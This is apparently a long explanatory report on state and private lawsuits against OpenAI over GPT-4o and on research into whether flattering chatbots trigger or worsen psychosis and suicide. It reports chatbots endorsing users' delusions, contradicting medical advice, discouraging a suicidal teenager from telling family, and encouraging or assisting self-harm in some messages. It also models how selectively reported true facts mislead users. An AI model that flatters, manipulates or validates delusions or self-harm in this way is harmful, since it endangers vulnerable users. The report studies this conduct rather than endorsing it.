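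Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued separately on 14 October. They share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their main claim is again that OpenAI promised safety it did not deliver. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of releasing one model after another with too little safety testing, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

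According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, friendliness matters in these cases because people trust a reassuring, agreeable chatbot and then give its advice more weight than it deserves. On this theory, sycophancy does damage even when the dangerous answer contains no flattery, because earlier flattery made the user believe it. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

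Other states have connected their interest more directly to the April 2025 update. When attorneys general demanded documents from OpenAI in June 2026, New York asked specifically about sycophancy, a request that The Innovation Attorney traces to the update in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. The update lasted only days, but it gave officials a named, documented fault that OpenAI had already admitted.

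### Which version each person was using

The table compares eight cases with the dates of GPT-4o's versions. It places each person by the date of their crisis, although several had been using ChatGPT for months by then.

| Person | What happened | Crisis in 2025 | GPT-4o version at the time | Compared with the April update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Lines | Delusions, suicide attempt | 1–28 March | January version, then the March version for the last day or so | Before |
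| Adam Raine | Died by suicide | 11 April | March version | Before |
| Alexander Taylor | Police killed him during a mental health crisis | 25 April | March version or the April update | During |
| Jacob Irwin | Psychosis, long hospital stays | 18 May to August | Restored version | After, though his physics talks began in April |
| Allan Brooks | Delusional spiral | May | Restored version | After |
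| Eugene Torres | Delusional spiral | May | Restored version | After |
| Zane Shamblin | Died by suicide | July | Restored version | After |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Killed his mother and himself | Early August | Restored version | After |

Only Taylor's crisis came while the April update was in ChatGPT. He died in Florida on the day OpenAI finished releasing it. Press reports that June described a man with a history of serious mental illness who had become attached to a character that ChatGPT played for him. The attachment began before the update, so the update can't have started his decline, though it might have made his last day worse.

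Irwin's case leaves the most room for doubt. If his conversations about physics became grandiose in the last week of April, the update could have introduced an idea that the restored version, aided by ChatGPT's memory, then encouraged. His lawyers do not give the dates of his April messages. His chat records would probably settle the question, because they would show how often ChatGPT praised him before 24 April, during the update, and after 29 April.

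A few people might have received the April update early through the A/B test, whose dates OpenAI has not given. Someone who had a crisis in mid-April could have been in that test, though this is unlikely for any one person.

So it is usually wrong to blame the sycophancy update for these cases. Two of the eight people reached their crisis before OpenAI released it, and five did so after OpenAI had withdrawn it. It is more accurate to say that at least three versions of GPT-4o tended to go along with people who were losing touch with reality or planning to die, and that the April update showed a related fault more crudely. This charge is worse for OpenAI because GPT-4o stayed the default model for more than a year, whereas a company can withdraw a bad update in a week.

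### How far the April admission helps the plaintiffs

The rollback matters in court mostly as evidence of what OpenAI knew, and its value depends on when the person was harmed. It is strong evidence for Brooks, Irwin, Shamblin and others whose crises came after 29 April. By then OpenAI had told the public that its model could be dangerously agreeable, and on 2 May it named mental health as one of the concerns. It had weeks or months in which it could have warned users or restored an older, less engaging model.

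OpenAI could reply that it had already removed the fault, but Altman had complained about more than one update.

The admission is much weaker evidence in the cases of Raine and Lines, because OpenAI made it after they had come to harm. Their lawyers need evidence from before 11 April for Raine and before 28 March for Lines. Some exists, including the strange emails Altman received in March, the warning against sycophancy in the February Model Spec, and OpenAI's study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which heavy users did badly. None of it concerns suicide as directly as the test results that the Raines' lawyers cite.

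Some of the claims may not depend on this question, because the private plaintiffs mostly sue under product liability law, and a strict liability claim over a product's design does not require them to show that the company was careless. They still have to show that the design caused the harm, which is usually the hardest part.

### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI gave its fullest answer in November 2025, in its formal response to the Raine suit. It denied responsibility for Adam's death and blamed, at least in part, his misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms of use required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. The company said Adam's chats showed that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

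The argument from the terms of use is the weakest. It might limit what OpenAI owes under a contract, but safeguards are meant to protect people like a suicidal 16-year-old, and millions of teenagers were using ChatGPT. The argument also doesn't apply to Brooks, an adult who asked about pi.

Prior illness is a stronger argument for OpenAI. Lines had a psychiatric diagnosis and had already suffered a manic episode on a plane before he told GPT-4o that he was the son of man, so OpenAI can reasonably argue that he might have had a crisis without GPT-4o. Brooks and Irwin had no psychiatric history, according to their lawyers. Even when a user was already ill, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI should have expected some of its hundreds of millions of users to be ill, and that a product can make an existing illness worse.

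If the figure of 100 referrals is right, ChatGPT did not simply ignore Adam's distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. The safeguard does not seem to have worked if a hundred referrals were followed by a hundred more conversations on the same subject. OpenAI itself says that its protections degrade in long conversations, which would explain the failure.

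In a different case, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argued that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument that it could not have known would be harder to make in the suicide cases, where users had often told ChatGPT plainly what they intended to do.

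Out of court, OpenAI emphasises what it has changed. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* reports that the company responded to the states' lawsuit by pointing to parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, while conceding that "no system can be perfect". It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. That average is compatible with a few teenagers, the ones the lawsuits are about, spending most of the day on it.

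Irwin's mother wrote to OpenAI in July 2025 to ask for help with the cost of her son's recovery. His lawyers allege that the talks that followed lasted six weeks and that the company was mainly interested in studying him to improve its models.

### Where the cases stand

By October 2026, private plaintiffs had filed dozens of suits against OpenAI. Courts have grouped many of the California cases in San Francisco under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, and Tech Justice Law expected its October suits to join them. In a coordinated proceeding like this, one judge handles the questions the cases share, such as which internal documents OpenAI must hand over, while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim.

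Bernard and Hendrix point out that nine more judges may consider much of the same evidence, because Florida and the eight other states are suing in their own courts. British Columbia also sued OpenAI in September. The eight states filed only in October, so their cases are at an early stage and their claims remain allegations. They may be hoping for a settlement, since Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion to end similar claims by nearly every state about children on Facebook and Instagram.

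Tech Justice Law describes the coordinated California cases as concerning "GPT-4o's design and deployment". The plaintiffs therefore do not need to show that anyone was using the April update, but they must show that a chatbot's personality can cause or worsen psychosis or lead to suicide, which the transcripts alone cannot prove.

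## Whether a flattering chatbot causes delusions or suicide

The lawsuits over GPT-4o depend on what would have happened to the same people without it, which no transcript can show. Researchers have studied this question through case reports, surveys, a mathematical model and chat logs. There is now fairly good evidence that an agreeable chatbot can make a delusion worse, but much weaker evidence that it can make a healthy person psychotic. Whether it can cause suicide is a separate question.

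### The sceptics' case

Sceptics start from base rates. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. A fairly typical estimate is that 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year, losing contact with reality, usually through delusions or hallucinations. At that rate, about 200,000 users would become psychotic within a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. At 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, close to the worldwide rate, 80,000 users would take their own lives each year, or more than 1,500 a week. Many of these people would have told ChatGPT what was happening to them, because people tell it all sorts of things. The New York Times found nearly 50 crises, a tiny number by comparison.

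Ill people may also seek out chatbots. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25 and used a screening questionnaire to identify those at higher risk of psychosis. The higher-risk group were no more likely to have tried a chatbot. But 22% of the users among them talked to one several times a day, compared with 10% of the other users, and their odds of seeing it as a therapist were about three times as high. Because the survey took place at a single point in time, it can't show whether higher risk led to heavy use or heavy use raised the risk. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) consider it equally plausible that existing illness leads people into intensive use, which then makes them worse.

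People had delusions about earlier technologies too. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1919 psychiatric paper on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, sometimes through invisible wires attached to the bed. Later patients believed that the radio and television sent them personal messages. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (2026) lists more recent versions, including microchips in the brain and the belief that one's life is a reality show. Few psychiatrists would say that television caused these illnesses, and ChatGPT may likewise be the subject of a delusion without being its cause. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, accept most of this argument but point out that books and films do not converse.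 A chatbot can reply to a user's delusion and agree with it.

The known cases are not a representative sample, because reporters and lawyers look for the worst outcomes, and a crisis that a chatbot helped to defuse doesn't lead to a lawsuit. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 news articles about only 36 cases. Among the 61 articles with enough detail to classify, 35 were about a suicide, and only one cited police or medical documents.

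### Scott Alexander's survey

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to get around this selection in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, an article on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to take a survey without telling them its subject, and 4,156 did. They reported 77 cases of AI psychosis among themselves, their families, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. If each respondent's group included about 150 people, that is 77 cases among 623,400 people, or about 1 in 8,000, which he rounded to 1 in 10,000 a year. To check the method, he also asked how many people in the same group had an identical twin or were called Michael, and the answers came out near the true rates.

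Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to sort and sounded at least somewhat psychotic.

| The person before and after using the chatbot | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had other risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factors, and picked up strange ideas but otherwise stayed mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factors, and became fully psychotic | 6 |

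Counting only the last group, Alexander estimated that AI psychosis affects about 1 person in 100,000 a year.

Other data also suggest that many of the people affected had been mentally ill before. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots harmed them. Of the 95 people who wrote about themselves, 55% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis. Only 9% of the relatives and friends who wrote about someone else mentioned one, but their form did not ask. A relative's statement that someone had no history of mental illness is therefore worth checking.

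The sceptics are right that publicised cases cannot show how common the problem is. But Alexander's strict figure leaves out most of the people a chatbot would be most likely to harm. A drug that caused heart attacks only in people with weak hearts would still be causing them. The figure is also based on six people whose friends described them, and those friends may not have known about an earlier diagnosis.

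The lack of a visible surge in psychosis doesn't prove much either. If chatbots caused every case in the strict group, the yearly rate would rise from 25 to 26 per 100,000, an increase that would show up in hardly any country's health statistics. Among 800 million users, that increase would still mean 8,000 more people a year.

### Causing, triggering, worsening and failing to interrupt

People who argue about whether chatbots "cause" psychosis often have different claims in mind.

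| Claim | What would have happened without the chatbot | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| It caused the illness | The person would have stayed well | A few cases with no known risk factors |
| It triggered the illness | A vulnerable person would have become ill later, or perhaps never | Case reports, often involving lost sleep or drugs as well |
| It worsened the illness | The person would have been ill, but less severely or for less time | Medical records, case reports and chat logs |
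| It failed to interrupt the illness | Much the same, though a better reply might have helped | Chat logs that contain clear warning signs |

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) described a possible case of illness triggered by a chatbot. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother, and the chatbot assured her that she was not crazy. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, she had also lost a lot of sleep and was taking prescription stimulants for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Either can contribute to psychosis, so the chatbot was one of at least three possible causes.

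In a British case, the chatbot is better described as worsening a man's illness than causing it. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, reported on a man in his 30s whose episode they attributed to drugs. The chatbot backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice. He would probably have become ill anyway, but the chatbot may have made him harder to treat by encouraging him to distrust his doctors.

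The largest set of medical records comes from Denmark, where Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients' records for words like "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have done harm, most often by worsening delusions. The search could find only cases that staff had recorded, so the true number is probably higher. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the work, thinks the evidence is now strong enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, but accepts that it does not prove causation. Some patients had used chatbots constructively, to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

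Clinicians mostly seem to accept that chatbots can worsen mental illness. The experiences that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described to the New York Times were overwhelmingly negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). The psychiatrist Keith Sakata, quoted in Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, thinks doctors should ask about AI use the way they ask about alcohol or sleep. The comparison is sensible because alcohol or lack of sleep can trigger an episode in a vulnerable person.

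### How a reasonable person could be misled

Case reports cannot show how a chatbot's agreement would produce a false belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) works out how it would do so in an imaginary user who reasons perfectly, changing her confidence after each piece of evidence by exactly as much as probability theory requires.

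She and the chatbot discuss a yes-or-no question in rounds. First she states an opinion, chosen at random but weighted by her confidence, so if she is 60% sure the answer is yes, she says yes 60% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence. When it is impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever evidence will most strengthen the opinion she just stated, making it up if necessary. She then updates her belief, wrongly assuming that the chatbot is always impartial.

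Suppose the question is whether a vaccine is dangerous, when in fact it is safe. Each piece of evidence is either worrying or reassuring. If the vaccine were dangerous, 60% of the evidence would be worrying, but since it is safe only 40% is. She starts at 50% and says she is worried. The chatbot finds one piece of each kind and mentions the worrying one. Her belief that the vaccine is dangerous becomes

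0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

She is now more likely to voice her worry in the next round, and so to get another worrying reply, which would make her about 69% sure. Once she has heard 12 more worrying items than reassuring ones, she is over 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals almost never happened. They were significantly more common when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and happened in half the conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that invented evidence at random also misled people, but less often, because its errors did not depend on what the user had said.

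A chatbot can do this even without lying. Suppose it has two pieces of evidence, each with a 40% chance of being worrying, and always reports the one that suits the user. When she voices worry, it can give her a worrying fact if at least one is worrying, which has a 1 − 0.6², or 64%, chance of happening. An impartial chatbot would give her one 40% of the time. When she says the vaccine is safe, the selective chatbot mentions a worrying fact only if both are worrying, which happens 16% of the time. If her belief in the danger is *b*, her chance of hearing a worrying fact is therefore 0.64*b* + 0.16(1 − *b*). This passes one half when *b* is about 71%, which she reaches after three worrying facts in a row. Beyond that point, the chatbot is more likely to push her further from the truth than to bring her back, although every statement it makes is true.

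Warning a user that the chatbot may be sycophantic helps, but only partly. If she knew that it always chose the fact that suited her, one worrying fact would raise her belief from 50% to about 57% instead of 60%. In the simulations, the warned user had to work out how sycophantic the chatbot was. She spiralled much less often than the unwarned user, but still more often than she would have with an impartial chatbot, unless the flattery was so frequent that she noticed it. A chatbot that selected true facts misled her more than one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

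This is a good argument that users need not be foolish to be misled, but it has two large gaps as an explanation of psychosis. First, the result depends on the user's starting belief. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have discovered faster-than-light travel would need 29 more favourable replies than unfavourable ones, not 12, and would seldom mention the idea at all. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that spirals become rarer when the user starts closer to the truth. Second, the user in the model has no friends, doctors or search engine to consult.

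The second gap is that the user in the model would change her mind if she got better evidence, whereas psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that resists contrary evidence. The model fits Allan Brooks, who stopped believing in his mathematical discovery after Gemini dismissed it, better than it fits someone in a manic episode.

### What the chat logs show

Moore and colleagues studied the real conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. They used another AI model to label the 391,562 messages and checked a sample by hand. They found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, and more than a third credited the user or their ideas with grand significance. In one message, a chatbot told a user that others would interview them, monitor them "a little" and eventually recruit them.

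The 70% figure sounds worse than it is, because the researchers' definition of sycophancy included summarising what the user had just said, which good therapists also do. The researchers had no logs from people who stayed well, so it is unclear whether the chatbot treated these 19 people differently.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used almost the same logs to study whether users were leading ChatGPT or ChatGPT was leading users. They labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, then tested how well earlier messages predicted later ones. Leaving out ChatGPT's messages made predictions of what users wrote next significantly worse, which would not have happened if ChatGPT had only echoed its users.

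A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. Over time, the largest effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, which on average roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion. Once the chatbot had called a theory a breakthrough, it tended to keep treating the theory as one. The chatbot's messages raised the odds that the user would endorse a delusion by a little under half, on average.

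The study by Mehta and colleagues is the best evidence so far that chatbots did more than reflect their users' illness, but they acknowledge that their method cannot prove causation. Something outside the chat, such as three nights without sleep, could make a user more delusional over several hours, and the chatbot's messages might then predict the decline without causing any of it. The 19 people studied also came forward because they were harmed, so they do not represent users in general.

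### Experiments and heavy users

Randomised experiments can show causation, but researchers have only run them on milder effects. In the experiments where people rated a sycophantic model more highly, it also made them more confident in their own beliefs and less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel or repair it, according to *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*. So a flattering chatbot can change how ordinary people judge their own conduct. Being too sure you were right in an argument with a flatmate is far from psychosis, but the same effect might matter more to someone who already suspects the flatmate of spying.

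*AI Psychosis* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a chatbot causes delusions. The researchers scored how much delusion-related language appeared as a conversation went on. This language escalated substantially less when they made the chatbot take the current score into account in its replies. This suggests that how a chatbot replies affects the course of a conversation, but what people write is only a rough guide to what they believe.

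In the month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users fared worst. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so the link between heavy use and bad outcomes is only a correlation. The study also measured loneliness and dependence, not delusions.

### OpenAI's figure of 0.07%

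In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 560,000 of its 800 million users. It is alarming that one company's chatbot talks to so many people who may be ill, but the estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT made ill. Critics nonetheless quoted it as a measure of harm.

OpenAI's figure could show harm only if it were higher than the rate among similar people who do not use ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not give. About 1 in 300 people has schizophrenia, more than four times the share OpenAI reported. This does not show that ChatGPT is safe either, because most people with schizophrenia would not show signs of it to a chatbot in any particular week.

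Rare conditions are also hard to count. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 healthy users, it would have produced 400,000 false alarms, most of the cases it counted. It could also have missed many people who kept their delusions to themselves or described them calmly.

### Flattery and its rivals

Even if chatbots do worsen delusions, flattery may not be the main reason. GPT-4o had at least three other features that could have contributed.

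Morrin and colleagues found that most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. They mention the sycophantic update, the extension of ChatGPT's memory in April, and the growing number of users as possible reasons. The timing is weak evidence for any of these, because only 86 of the 185 reports gave a date and the survey opened in August 2025, when people would mostly have had recent events to report. Even if the dates reflect a real pattern, they can't separate the effect of memory from that of flattery, because both changes came in the same month. A chatbot that remembers past conversations can bring up a user's delusion again even if its tone is neutral.

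**Long conversations.** OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards weaken over a long exchange. The chatbot's tendency to agree with its own earlier messages would make this worse. Mehta and colleagues treat that tendency as separate from sycophancy and found it more influential. But the two overlap, because a chatbot may be repeating a delusion that it endorsed earlier by agreeing with the user. Long sessions also cut into sleep. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes people drifting over days or weeks while they sleep less and withdraw from others, and either change could harm them regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

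Making a chatbot less flattering would not fix weak crisis handling. A blunt chatbot could still miss that a user hasn't slept for four days. It would need to recognise such signs and respond, perhaps by ending the discussion of the user's theory and suggesting that they call someone.

These explanations call for different fixes. If flattery is the main problem, OpenAI should change how it trains its models. If the main problem is the chatbot's memory or the length of conversations, resetting the chatbot every few hours might help more than any change to its personality. The experiments support flattery as a contributor, and the chat logs suggest that length matters too, but nobody has tested these explanations against each other in people who became ill.

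### Suicide

A person can want to die without believing anything false, so the vaccine model does not apply. A chatbot could add to the risk of suicide through excessive agreement, either by affirming that things are hopeless or by discouraging the person from telling their family. It could also give dangerous information or fail to direct the person to help, but these are safety failures that an unfriendly chatbot could commit just as easily.

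Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings in 66% of cases, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%. In about 10% they encouraged self-harm or helped with it. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The sample is very small, but a failure rate anywhere near 10% would be unacceptable in a service that may have over a million users in severe distress, a figure that *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* attributes to OpenAI's data.

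Talking about suicidal thoughts can help people, and therapists routinely acknowledge the pain behind them, so sympathy was not the failure. The danger comes when a chatbot goes from agreeing that someone is in pain to agreeing with their plan, or with their wish to hide it.

The evidence that chatbots make people suicidal is weaker than the evidence that they cause delusions. No experiment has tested it directly, press reports are most selective on this question, and only 4 of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed described a death by suicide. The claim that ChatGPT failed to interrupt a crisis is much easier to support, because it does not require showing what made the person suicidal. Many suicidal crises pass, so a reply that helps someone through a single night can matter a great deal. For the same reason, ChatGPT has probably helped some people survive, though nobody has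 counted them.

### The study that would decide

Mehta and colleagues point out that an experiment giving some people a chatbot that encourages delusions would be unethical. OpenAI could instead randomly assign users to keep the current ChatGPT or get a version that should be safer, so that nobody got anything worse than they already had. One version would be less agreeable, another would have limited memory, and a third would start afresh after a long exchange. If fewer people using one of these versions than using the current ChatGPT showed signs of psychosis over the following months, the changed feature would be a cause. If the rate was the same in every group, the sceptics would have a strong case.

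OpenAI has enough users to run this experiment. By its own estimate, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about 700 people in an unchanged group of a million. If a safer version cut that by a fifth, to 560 in a second group of a million, the difference of 140 would be about four times what chance usually produces. But a less agreeable chatbot might only make people stop describing their delusions to it. The researchers would therefore also need hospital records from people who had agreed to share them, and much larger groups, since only about 125 in a million people would develop a psychotic disorder in six months.

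OpenAI may already hold the data for a quicker but rougher test. On 7 August 2025 it moved all its free users from GPT-4o to GPT-5 without giving them a choice. The company could count how many of them showed signs of psychosis or mania in the weeks before and after that date. A sudden drop would be hard to explain by illness alone. The test would not show which difference between the models was responsible, and it would be of little use for studying suicide deaths, which are too rare and too often unknown to OpenAI to count this way.
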